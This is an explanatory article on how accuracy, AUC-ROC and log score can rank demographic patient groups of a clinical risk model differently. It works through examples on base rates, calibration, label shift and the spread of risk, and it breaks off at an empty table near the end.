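# Why AUC-ROC, accuracy and log score can rank patient groups of a clinical classifier differently

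## The three metrics and a case where they disagree

A clinical classifier is a statistical model that uses facts in a patient's record (age, diagnoses, blood results) to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will suffer some later event, such as death in hospital. Developers fit these models to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. Older models mostly use regression, and newer ones often use machine learning.

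*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a survey of 2,203 hospitals that 70% of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their health. Sepsis alerts are a typical example. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the previous year's survey, 82% of the hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias.

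Used loosely, "accuracy" can mean any of several metrics. A simple way to check for bias is to calculate one of them for two groups of patients and compare the results, but the answer may depend on which metric is used. A model can have higher accuracy and a higher AUC-ROC for one demographic group and still give that group worse probabilities, which show up as a worse log score.

### From a risk score to a decision

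A patient's risk score is the probability that the model gives them. To turn scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold. The model then flags every patient whose score is at or above it for treatment, further testing or closer monitoring.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use a real case involving ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use this estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A commonly recommended threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine advanced operations on women with benign tumours for every one on a woman with a malignant tumour. The reason for accepting this is that a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessarily large operation. Clinicians from several countries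 gave thresholds ranging from 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations per cancer) to 40% (up to three for every two cancers). Van Calster and colleagues think the threshold should be based on medical arguments like these rather than a search for the value that makes a statistic look best.

Once there is a threshold, every patient falls into one of four cells. In a validation study of 894 women, ADNEX at the 10% threshold gave these counts:

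| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 414 true positives | 164 false positives |
| Not flagged | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives |

The left column adds up to 434 women with cancer, or 49% of the total. That 49% is the base rate, the share of a group's patients who have the outcome, whatever the model predicted for them. Medical papers usually call it prevalence.

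Two further rates describe the columns separately. The true-positive rate (sensitivity) is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The true-negative rate (specificity) is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Reducing the threshold never lowers the true-positive rate and never raises the true-negative rate, so a low threshold like 10% tends to give a high true-positive rate and a modest true-negative rate. Both rates group patients by outcome, which nobody knows on the day of the decision, so they are used to grade the model afterwards.

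### Accuracy, AUC-ROC and log score

**Accuracy** is the share of patients whom the model classifies correctly at one threshold:

accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all patients

For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, accuracy is (414 + 296) / 894, or 79.4%. This calculation counts a missed cancer and a needless operation as one error each. Accuracy also generally changes with the threshold, even for the same model and the same women.

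**AUC-ROC**, or AUC for short, is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher risk score than a random patient without it, with ties counting half:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

A "pair" is one patient with the outcome and one without, and it is in the right order if the patient with the outcome has the higher score. The ADNEX study has 434 × 460 = 199,640 such pairs, and the AUC is 0.91. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of patient apart gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUC-ROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against one minus the true-negative rate at every threshold. This area equals the AUC calculated from pairs, and neither calculation requires choosing a single threshold.

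**Log score** is the average, over all patients, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

log score = −(1/N) × Σ [ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

Here N is the number of patients, p is a patient's risk score, and y is 1 if the patient had the outcome and 0 if not. One of the two terms is always zero, which leaves ln p for a patient who had the outcome and ln(1 − p) for one who did not. The result is a loss, so lower is better, and zero would mean the model gave every patient's actual outcome a probability of 100%. Machine-learning papers mostly call it log loss or cross-entropy.

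The penalty rises steeply as the probability the model gave to the actual outcome falls. A patient adds 0.105 to the sum if that probability was 90%, 0.693 if it was 50%, 2.303 if it was 10%, and 4.605 if it was 1%. If the model gave a probability of zero to something that then happens, the whole score is infinite. A model that gives every patient 50% has a log score of 0.693 in any group, which is a useful reference point for reading the results. Some authors report the total instead of the average. Van Calster and colleagues report a total of 370 for ADNEX over 894 women, or 0.41 per patient.

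Accuracy therefore depends only on which side of the threshold each patient falls, AUC only on the order of the scores, and the log score on the probabilities themselves.

### One model, two groups

Suppose a hospital uses one model to predict whether patients will die during their stay, and tests it on 1,000 patients from each of two demographic groups, A and B. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the model gives only two different scores within each group.

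| Group | Risk score | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| A | 0.6 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| B | 0.4 | 850 | 34 | 816 |
| B | 0.9 | 150 | 96 | 54 |

In Group A 200 patients die, a base rate of 20%. In Group B 130 die, a base rate of 13%.

**Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.** The model flags the 200 patients in Group A who score 0.6 and the 150 in Group B who score 0.9. Group A has 120 true positives and 720 true negatives, so its accuracy is 840 / 1,000 = 84.0%. Group B has 96 true positives and 816 true negatives, so its accuracy is 912 / 1,000 = 91.2%.

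Patients who die and patients who survive both contribute to the gap. The model flags 60.0% of those who die in Group A (120 of 200) and 73.8% in Group B (96 of 130). It correctly leaves unflagged 90.0% of those who survive in Group A (720 of 800) and 93.8% in Group B (816 of 870).

**AUC.** Group A has 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. They divide as follows:

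- right order (died with 0.6, survived with 0.1): 120 × 720 = 86,400
- tied (both with 0.6, or both with 0.1): 120 × 80 + 80 × 720 = 67,200
- wrong order (died with 0.1, survived with 0.6): 80 × 80 = 6,400

Half of the ties is 33,600, so the AUC is (86,400 + 33,600) / 160,000 = 0.750.

Group B has 130 × 870 = 113,100 pairs:

- right order (died with 0.9, survived with 0.4): 96 × 816 = 78,336
- tied: 96 × 54 + 34 × 816 = 32,928
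- wrong order (died with 0.4, survived with 0.9): 34 × 54 = 1,836

The AUC is (78,336 + 16,464) / 113,100 = 0.838. Ties are far more common here than with a real model, whose scores take many values, and the half-points for ties contribute substantially to both results. Both can be checked quickly, because when a model gives only two scores and the threshold lies between them, the AUC equals the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. For Group A, this gives (0.600 + 0.900) / 2 = 0.750.

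The log score is calculated from the probability the classifier gave to each patient's actual outcome. This is the risk score for a patient who died and one minus the risk score for a survivor. Each group has four kinds of patient, one for each combination of score and outcome.

| Group | Score and outcome | Patients | Probability given to what happened | Loss per patient | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
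| A | 0.1, died | 80 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 184.2 |
| A | 0.1, survived | 720 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 75.9 |
| A | 0.6, died | 120 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 61.3 |
| A | 0.6, survived | 80 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 73.3 |
| B | 0.4, died | 34 | 0.4 | 0.916 | 31.2 |
| B | 0.4, survived | 816 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 416.8 |
| B | 0.9, died | 96 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 10.1 |
| B | 0.9, survived | 54 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 124.3 |

The losses add up to 394.7 in Group A and 582.4 in Group B. Dividing each by 1,000 patients gives log scores of 0.395 and 0.582.

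Side by side:

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Better for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 0.5 (higher is better) | 84.0% | 91.2% | B |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.750 | 0.838 | B |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.395 | 0.582 | A |

None of these differences is small, and none comes from an arithmetic error. A hospital that looked at accuracy and AUC would conclude that its model works better for Group B and might look for ways to help Group A, while a hospital that looked at the log score would worry about Group B.

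Published research suggests that the first hospital is the more likely one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated binary classifiers. At the general machine-learning conference (ICML) and the one on fairness and accountability (FAccT), accuracy was the most common metric, used in more than half of the cases, followed by AUC. At the conference on machine learning for health (CHIL), AUC was the most common. Log loss appeared in fewer than 5% of cases. Conference papers are only indirect evidence about what hospitals compute, but an evaluation that followed the same habits would include the first two rows of the table above and omit the last.

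The pattern also occurs in real data. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports it for APACHE IV, a score that predicts intensive-care patients' risk of dying in hospital. In the public part of the eICU dataset, accuracy and AUC were better for African American than for Caucasian patients, but the predicted probabilities matched actual death rates much less closely for African American patients.

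To understand either case, we need to distinguish three quantities. The first is the base rate, which is 20% in Group A and 13% in Group B. The second is sharpness, which is how far the patients' risks spread from their group's base rate after we replace each score with the death rate observed at that score. The third is calibration, the agreement between risk scores and observed frequencies. If the scores are calibrated, 30% of patients with a score of 30% die.

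## Accuracy depends on how common the outcome is

Of these three quantities, the base rate has the most direct effect on accuracy. The correctly classified patients in a group are the patients with the outcome whom the model flags, plus the patients without it whom the model leaves alone. As shares of the whole group, these add up to

accuracy = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × true-negative rate

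For Group A this gives 0.20 × 0.600 + 0.80 × 0.900 = 0.840, and for Group B it gives 0.13 × 0.738 + 0.87 × 0.938 = 0.912. These are the same figures as before.

Accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the two rates, and the base rate sets the weights. Unless the two rates happen to be equal, a group's accuracy can go up or down while the model separates its patients exactly as well as it did before. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, rearrange the formula to show the direction:

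accuracy = true-negative rate + base rate × (true-positive rate − true-negative rate)

If a test's true-positive rate is lower than its true-negative rate, its accuracy falls as the outcome becomes more common. For example, the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart tracing taken during exertion, detects coronary disease with a true-positive rate of 60% and a true-negative rate of 91%. Its accuracy is 89.4% among patients with a low prior suspicion of disease (base rate 5%), 75.5% at a base rate of 50%, and 63.1% at a base rate of 90%.

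Grunau and Linn also work out an example with two age groups. At its usual cut-off, a blood test for prostate cancer has a true-positive rate of 21% and a true-negative rate of 91%. They apply these rates to both ages, with a base rate of 40% at age 50 and 80% at age 70. Accuracy is 63% for the younger men and 35% for the older ones, and the whole 28-point gap comes from the difference in base rates.

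Accuracy can be lower in the group with the rarer outcome. At its 10% threshold, ADNEX has a higher true-positive rate (95%) than true-negative rate (64%), so its accuracy would fall from 79.4% to 70.6% in a clinic where 20% of the tumours were malignant instead of 49%.

### The no-information rate

The no-information rate is the accuracy of the best rule that ignores the patients' records. When the base rate is below 50%, that rule flags nobody, so its accuracy is one minus the base rate. For a rare disease, this accuracy can be extremely high. In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), the biostatistician Frank Harrell gives the example of a sample with 1,000 diseased patients and a million healthy ones, where calling everyone healthy is right 99.9% of the time.

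An accuracy figure means little until we compare it with the share of cases in the most common class. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) point out in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* that 90% accuracy is worse than useless if 95% of the cases belong to one class. Always predicting that class would be 95% accurate.

The no-information rate is 80% in Group A and 87% in Group B. The model's accuracy is 4.0 points above that rate in Group A and 4.2 points above it in Group B, but Group B had less room for improvement. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends dividing the model's error by the error of the best uninformed rule. The model makes 20% fewer errors than that rule in Group A (160 instead of 200) and 32% fewer in Group B (88 instead of 130), so Group B's lead in accuracy is not just due to its lower base rate.

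### Two calibrated groups that differ only in base rate

We can isolate the effect of the base rate by assuming that the model's scores come from a single test, which is positive for 60% of the patients who will die and negative for 90% of those who will survive. At a base rate of 20%, the scores and deaths match Group A's exactly. Group C is a new group of 1,000 patients who take the same test, but only 5% of them die. The model gives each patient the correct risk for their test result.

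| | Group A | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 5% |
| Positive tests (of whom died) | 200 (120) | 125 (30) |
| Risk score after a positive test | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Negative tests (of whom died) | 800 (80) | 875 (20) |
| Risk score after a negative test | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| AUC | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Patients flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 200 | 0 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 84.0% | 95.0% |

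Both groups are perfectly calibrated, and the test is equally good in each at separating patients who die from those who survive. Yet accuracy is 11 points higher in Group C. The log score is also better there, at 0.164 against 0.395.

The 11-point difference has two causes. If the hospital still flagged every patient with a positive test, accuracy in Group C would be 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 88.5%. That is 4.5 points above Group A, because survivors make up more of Group C and the test is right more often for survivors. The other 6.5 points come from a change in decisions. A positive test no longer raises any patient's risk above 0.5, so the model flags nobody, misses all 50 deaths, and has an accuracy equal to the no-information rate.

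That result follows from the threshold, not from a failure of the model. If a false alarm did as much harm as a missed death, it would be right not to flag a patient with a 24% risk, because the flag would be wrong about three times in four. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that a classifier that always predicts the more common class is bad only when the errors it makes are the more harmful ones.

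### Label shift and reweighting

Groups A and C are an example of label shift, in which two groups have different base rates but patients with the same outcome look alike in both. In both groups, the test is positive for 60% of patients who die and 10% of those who survive. Under label shift, a fixed rule for flagging patients has the same true-positive and true-negative rates in every group, and only the weights in the accuracy formula change.

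This suggests a way to compare groups more fairly, which is to reweight one of them to the other's base rate. Each patient with the outcome gets a weight equal to the target base rate divided by the group's own, and each patient without it gets the corresponding ratio for the absence of the outcome. To bring Group B to 20%, every death counts 0.20/0.13 = 1.54 times and every survivor 0.80/0.87 = 0.92 times. There is no need to build a new sample. As Ferrer notes, it is enough to put the new base rate into the formula:

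0.20 × 0.738 + 0.80 × 0.938 = 89.8%

Group B's lead over Group A shrinks from 7.2 points to 5.8, so about 1.4 points of it came from the difference in base rates. The rest comes from Group B's better true-positive and true-negative rates. The split depends somewhat on which base rate we use for both groups. If we lower Group A's base rate to 13% instead, its accuracy rises to 86.1%, and the difference in base rates accounts for 2.1 points.

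This calculation holds the decisions fixed. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores et al.) instead adjusts the risk scores to the new base rate before applying the threshold, as a doctor would if they knew the disease was rarer in this clinic. The adjustment multiplies the odds of each score by the ratio of the new base rate's odds to the old base rate's odds. Group A's scores of 0.10 and 0.60 become 0.023 and 0.24 in Group C.

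The method works only if the original scores are correct probabilities, and Group B's are not. Its lower score is 0.40, but only 4% of the patients with that score died (34 of 850). Adjusting the death rate from 13% to 20% raises this score to 0.53, just above the threshold. The model would then flag all 1,000 patients, and its reweighted accuracy would be 20%. If we first replace the scores with the observed death rates, the adjusted risks are about 0.07 and 0.75, the model flags the same patients as before, and accuracy is again 89.8%.

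The label shift assumption suits some medical problems better than others. Flores and colleagues connect it to cases where the condition causes the findings, as a tumour causes what the surgeon sees on a scan. When a model forecasts a later event, the findings come first, and it may be more natural to assume that patients with the same findings have the same risk in both groups (covariate shift). Predicting death in hospital looks more like the second kind of problem, although Flores and colleagues apply their adjustment to hospital deaths in the eICU data.

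Even for diagnostic tests, the true-positive and true-negative rates can change with prevalence. Where a disease is more common, patients may have it in a more advanced form, and patients without it may look less healthy. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a significant link between prevalence and one of the two rates in about a third of them. In the pooled analysis, the true-negative rate fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in prevalence. If we read these as percentage points and apply them to the seven-point change in Group B, the true-negative rate would drop by 0.7 to 3.5 points, and the reweighted accuracy would be between 87.0% and 89.2% instead of 89.8%. This is a rough extrapolation from diagnostic tests to a mortality model, and it assumes the true-positive rate stays the same.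 Still, the error from treating both rates as constant could be as large as the 1.4 points that the reweighting was meant to measure.

### One threshold and equal costs

Reweighting doesn't fix two other limits of accuracy. The first is that accuracy describes the model at only one threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy is higher in Group B. At 0.3, nothing changes in Group A, but every patient in Group B scores above the threshold, so the model flags them all and accuracy in Group B falls to 13.0%. Real scores are less clustered than these, so a real model's accuracy would rarely change this much, but the order of two groups can still depend on the threshold.

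Accuracy is also limited because it gives a missed case and a false alarm the same weight. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores and colleagues use prostate cancer screening as an example. A missed cancer may kill the patient, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Few people would consider these equally bad, and patients differ in how they weigh them.

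Lombardo and colleagues give an example in which weighting the errors reverses the ranking of two classifiers. In their example, 20 of 100 people have the outcome, and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The first classifier flags nobody and is 80% accurate. The second finds 15 of the 20 cases but raises 30 false alarms, so it is 65% accurate. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 9, the first classifier's errors total 20 × 9 = 180 and the second's total 5 × 9 + 30 = 75. Lombardo and colleagues propose a weighted accuracy, in which each person counts in proportion to how bad it is to misclassify them. It is 31% for the first classifier and 71% for the second.

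The same thing happens in Group C. If a missed death counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the right threshold for calibrated scores is 10%, and the model would flag the 125 patients who score 0.24. These include 30 of the 50 patients who die, so the weighted error total falls from 450 to 275, but accuracy falls from 95.0% to 88.5%.

Van Calster and colleagues found a similar effect when they recalibrated ADNEX. The original model had underestimated the risks, with 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. Correcting the probabilities raised the true-positive rate at the 10% threshold but lowered the true-negative rate and overall accuracy. They call accuracy improper at that threshold, meaning that a model with wrong probabilities can have higher expected accuracy than one with the right probabilities. Accuracy avoids this problem only at a threshold of 0.5, where the two kinds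 of error are equally harmful.

### Balanced accuracy

A common remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. It equals the accuracy the classifier would have, with the same two rates, if half the patients had the outcome. A classifier that flags nobody always has a balanced accuracy of 50%. In an example from *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025), only 5% of cases are positive, so such a classifier would have an ordinary accuracy of 95%.

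Balanced accuracy is better than ordinary accuracy for comparing groups because the base rate no longer sets the weights on sensitivity and specificity. But the base rate can still affect the decisions. At a threshold of 0.5, balanced accuracy is 75% in Group A and 50% in Group C, even though both groups' scores come from the same test and are correct. Group C therefore looks much worse served than Group A, although it looked better served under ordinary accuracy.

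Ferrer shows that balanced accuracy also implicitly weights each error by the inverse of how common the patient's true class is. In Group A, with 800 survivors and 200 deaths, a missed death therefore counts as much as four false alarms, compared with 6.7 in Group B and 19 in Group C. It is hard to think of a medical reason why a missed death should count more in one demographic group than in another just because fewer of its members die. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that rebalancing reflects the real harm of errors only when misses are more harmful than false alarms in the same proportion as the outcome is rare.

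Balanced accuracy also leaves the conflicting rankings of Groups A and B unresolved. It is 75.0% for A and 83.8% for B, a slightly wider gap than in ordinary accuracy, and like ordinary accuracy it doesn't reflect Group B's poor probabilities.

### Whether to judge risk models by classification at all

Harrell would reject both versions of accuracy. He argues that a classification mixes a prediction with a decision, and so decides how serious each kind of error is on behalf of people who may disagree. A probability leaves that judgement to them and also gives the chance that their decision is wrong. If a patient has a 10% risk and the doctor does not treat, the chance that this is a mistake is 10%. In *damage caused by classification* (2017), he makes the same objection to the true-positive and true-negative rates, which he regards as one-sided versions of accuracy, so averaging them into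 balanced accuracy would not resolve it.

Harrell argues that doctors often do not have to make a yes-or-no decision. When the risk is middling, the best choice may be to order another test. A doctor can start a drug at a low dose and change it later, and even with surgery, which nobody can undo, the doctor can choose when to operate. Where a yes-or-no choice is unavoidable, Harrell wants the doctor to make it at the bedside, where the patient's preferences are known, rather than have the analyst make it in advance.

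This is persuasive for a model that shows a doctor a percentage. It is less so for an alert that either fires or does not, because someone has already chosen the threshold and staff never see the probability. Good probabilities do little to help the ward if that threshold is wrong. Ferrer and colleagues argue that when users receive only a decision, the evaluation should cover that decision, including the threshold the system will apply.

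The two sides partly agree. Ferrer and colleagues also want to evaluate the probabilities themselves when it isn't known in advance how bad each kind of error is. For fixed decisions they recommend the expected cost, an average in which each kind of error has its own weight (net benefit is closely related). Accuracy is the special case where the weights are equal, so even on their view a hospital should report accuracy for a sepsis alert only if it thinks missing a case of sepsis is no worse than a false alarm.

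## AUC-ROC measures ranking inside one group

AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold and gives the base rate no direct weight. This avoids two of the problems with accuracy.

### Two changes that leave AUC the same

AUC does not measure calibration, because it stays the same under any change to the scores that keeps patients in the same order. If we replace Group B's scores of 0.4 and 0.9 with the observed death rates of 4% and 64%, the AUC is still 0.838. It would also be 0.838 if the model gave the two kinds of patient scores of 0.998 and 0.999.

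*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* (Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of predicting death in hospital within 30 days for 9,806 intensive-care patients. One was SAPS-II, an older hospital score that adds up points for how ill a patient is. A published formula converts the points into a probability. The formula keeps patients in the same order, so the points and probabilities have the same AUC, 0.793.

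SAPS-II's probabilities were poor. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 for survival), was 0.183, and lower is better. About 10.6% of the patients died, so a model that gave everyone a 10.6% probability of death would have had a Brier score of 0.095. SAPS-II ranked patients far better than such a model, which would have an AUC of 0.5, but had a Brier score about twice as high.

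AUC also stays the same under label shift, which is why Groups A and C both have an AUC of 0.750 although their base rates are 20% and 5%. If we double the number of survivors in Group A but still give 90% of them the low score, the numbers of correctly ordered, tied and wrongly ordered pairs all double, so their shares do not change.

Researchers use this when they build test sets. Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, tested a model on 1,443 yes-or-no questions about emergency patients. For each question, they kept every patient with the outcome and randomly drew an equal number without it. This sampling does not bias the AUC, but it changes calibration, and the researchers warn that their calibration figures do not describe an ordinary emergency department.

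### How the spread of risk changes AUC

Two groups with the same base rate and perfectly calibrated scores can have very different AUCs. Suppose Group D has 1,000 patients, half with a 15% risk of death and half with a 25% risk, and the model gives each patient their true risk as a score.

| Risk score | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 500 | 75 | 425 |
| 0.25 | 500 | 125 | 375 |

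The base rate is 20%, as in Group A, and there are again 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs. Of these, 125 × 425 = 53,125 are in the right order and 75 × 425 + 125 × 375 = 78,750 are tied. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (53,125 + 39,375) / 160,000 = 0.578, compared with 0.750 in Group A.

Patients at 15% and 25% risk in Group D are hard to tell apart by who will die, because many of those at 15% die and most of those at 25% survive. The model is not doing a worse job in this group. Ranking by true risk gives the highest expected AUC, so no model could be expected to rank these patients better if the records contain nothing else that bears on their risk.

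For calibrated scores there is an exact formula. Let S be the average difference in risk between two patients drawn at random from the group. Then

AUC = ½ + ½ × S / S_max, where S_max = 2 × base rate × (1 − base rate)

If two patients have risks p and q, with p higher, the chance that only the higher-risk patient dies is p(1 − q), and the chance that only the lower-risk patient dies is q(1 − p). The difference is p − q. Averaged over random pairs, the share in the right order therefore exceeds the share in the wrong order by S. Only pairs in which exactly one patient dies count towards the AUC, and the chance of drawing such a pair is S_max, so S / S_max is the excess as a share of the pairs that count.

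S_max is also the largest value S can take at a given base rate. A group reaches it only if every patient's risk is 0 or 1.

| | Group A | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| S | 0.160 | 0.0475 | 0.050 |
| S_max | 0.320 | 0.095 | 0.320 |
| S / S_max | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| AUC | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.578 |

In both Group C and Group D, two random patients differ in risk by about five percentage points on average. In Group C, that is half of the largest possible average difference, because so few patients die. In Group D, it is less than a sixth. AUC measures how close the average difference comes to the largest possible for the group's base rate, which a model would reach only if it were certain about every patient.

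Group B's scores are not calibrated, so the formula must use the observed death rates instead. These give S = 0.153 and S_max = 0.226, and the same AUC as before, 0.838. Group B's higher AUC means that the model sorts its patients better, and does not depend on whether the predicted probabilities are right.

### The AUC to expect from a group's case mix

The statistician David van Klaveren and colleagues proposed a benchmark that accounts for the spread of risk. Their model-based concordance is the AUC that a model would have in a group if all its risk scores were correct. We need the group's scores to calculate it, but not the outcomes. For a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, we can put the scores into the formula above and use their average as the base rate.

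The benchmark helps explain an AUC gap between two groups. If the expected AUCs differ, the groups differ in case mix, at least as measured by the model's scores. If a group's observed AUC differs from its expected AUC by more than chance would explain, some of the scores are wrong. In both Group A and Group D, the observed AUC equals the expected AUC, so the whole gap of 0.172 between them comes from case mix.

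In Group B, by contrast, the observed AUC of 0.838 is well above the 0.628 expected if the scores were correct. The scores average 0.475, so if they were correct, 475 patients would die instead of 130. The model separates these patients much better than expected because the odds of death at the two scores are further apart than the scores imply.

A group may not be getting the best possible predictions even when its observed AUC equals its expected AUC, because the expected AUC depends on the information the model has. Suppose the hospital orders fewer blood tests for Group D, and the missing results would have shown that some patients had a 2% risk and others a 60% risk. The model could still be calibrated with scores of 0.15 and 0.25, and the observed AUC would equal the expected one. The AUC would then be low because the records are incomplete, not because the patients have similar underlying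 risks.

### Prognosis and diagnosis

Group A differs from Group C by label shift and, we can assume, from Group D by covariate shift. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the kind of shift to expect depends on the direction of cause and effect. The paper treats a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, but not in how those causes produce effects.

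A prognostic model usually predicts effects from causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. A different case mix then means a different distribution of ages and cholesterol levels, which is a covariate shift. If the model's scores are correct for each combination of features, it stays calibrated under this shift, but its AUC can rise or fall with the spread of risk.

Diagnosis usually means inferring a cause from its effects. A heart attack produces chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing, and the model uses these to infer the heart attack. If the case mix changes only in how common heart attacks are, which is called label shift, the AUC stays the same but calibration gets worse.

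A simulation by van Amsterdam illustrates both cases with a single predictor in three imaginary settings. For prognosis, the patients' risks follow a different distribution in each setting. For diagnosis, only the base rate changes. We can work out the AUCs directly from the distributions:

| Setting | Prognosis: base rate | Prognosis: AUC | Diagnosis: base rate | Diagnosis: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
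| Screening | 9% | 0.70 | 20% | 0.76 |
| General practice | 33% | 0.65 | 33% | 0.76 |
| Hospital | 33% | 0.61 | 50% | 0.76 |

For prognosis, general practice and the hospital have the same base rate, so the fall in AUC from 0.65 to 0.61 comes entirely from patients' risks lying closer together. For diagnosis, the AUC stays at 0.76 across settings, but the predicted risks can be seriously wrong. The model fitted to the screening setting, if used in the hospital, gives a 20% risk to a patient whose actual risk is 50%.

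Van Amsterdam therefore expects a prognostic model's AUC to change when the model moves to a new setting and is not concerned by that alone, but thinks a marked change in calibration may warrant further research. For a diagnostic model, the roles of AUC and calibration are reversed. A model also looks more robust if only one of the two stays steady across settings than if both do, because when both stay steady the settings probably did not differ enough to test the model.

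The evidence from real models is limited. In a database of published cardiovascular models, van Amsterdam found that AUC varied more between studies for prognostic models than for diagnostic models, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models, too few for a firm comparison.

The theory also assumes that patients with the same recorded features have the same risk in every group, which may not hold for demographic groups. One group might get treatment later, or the same diagnosis code might cover milder disease in one group. Calibration, AUC or both may then differ between groups. Both can also change when a third factor causes the predictor and the outcome, as smoking does when a model predicts lung cancer from yellow fingers.

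*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen, 2025) points out that using a risk marker unchanged in a new population assumes that the same result means the same risk there as in the original population. The usual adjustment for prevalence assumes instead that the true-positive and true-negative rates stay the same.

### AUC falls with age in two recent studies

Both of the 2026 studies introduced above report lower AUCs for older patients, who also had the outcome more often. The intensive-care study by Ismukhamedova and colleagues gives these figures for a model that uses data from the first six hours of the stay:

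| Age | Patients | Died within 30 days | AUC | Average prediction minus death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–49 | 1,968 | 5.8% | 0.955 | +0.4 points |
| 50–64 | 2,842 | 8.9% | 0.901 | 0.0 points |
| 65–79 | 3,156 | 11.4% | 0.878 | −0.5 points |
| 80 and over | 1,840 | 17.1% | 0.853 | −0.3 points |

Shafiq and colleagues found a similar pattern across their 1,443 questions. AUC fell from 0.928 in patients under 40 to 0.868 in those aged 85 and over, while the share with the outcome rose from 0.265 to 0.599. Those shares come from the sampled test set, so they are not real base rates. The confidence intervals of most age bands overlap, and only ages 40–54 and 85 and over clearly differ from each other.

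The higher event rate alone cannot explain the lower AUC, because changing only the base rate leaves AUC the same. Something else must differ between young and old patients, and the spread of risk is the obvious candidate. Shafiq and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with case mix but does not establish it as the cause.

In the intensive-care data, the average prediction is close to the death rate in every age band. This does not prove that the scores are right at every level, but if they roughly are, the formula gives S from the AUC and the death rate. On that assumption, two random patients under 50 differ in risk by about 10 percentage points on average, out of a possible 11. Two random patients aged 80 and over differ by about 20 points, out of a possible 28.

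So the older patients' risks are further apart in absolute terms, but the model is further from certainty about who will die. That makes medical sense if most young patients in intensive care are very likely to recover and a few are obviously dying, while many patients over 80 fall in between. The same pattern would appear if the first six hours of data left out something important about older patients, such as how frail they were before admission. AUC alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

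Ismukhamedova and colleagues flagged the oldest group in their audit because its AUC was more than 0.03 below the overall AUC. By van Amsterdam's argument, that is a weak reason to worry about a prognostic model. The audit also found a larger calibration error for Black patients, whose average prediction was 2.4 points above their death rate of 7.7%, compared with a difference of 0.4 points for White patients. But the AUC was higher for Black patients (0.906 against 0.888, with overlapping confidence intervals), so comparing AUCs alone would have given no reason to check their predictions.

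### AUC as an average of accuracies

AUC looks quite unlike accuracy, but for a calibrated model it equals accuracy averaged over a range of base rates. Flores and colleagues prove a version of this in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. The calculation has four steps:

1. Reweight the group so that half of its patients die, and adjust the calibrated scores to this new base rate.
2. Draw a patient at random from the balanced group, and call their adjusted score t.
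3. Imagine a clinic with a base rate of 1 − t. Adjust the scores again to that base rate, and flag every patient at or above 0.5. This flags exactly the patients whose balanced scores are at least t.
4. Calculate the accuracy in that clinic, and average it over all the patients who might have been drawn.

Balancing Group A, so that equal numbers die and survive, changes the scores of 0.1 and 0.6 to 0.308 and 0.857. Since 60% of those who die and 10% of those who survive have the higher score, 35% of the balanced group has it.

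| Score drawn (t) | Chance of drawing it | Base rate (1 − t) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
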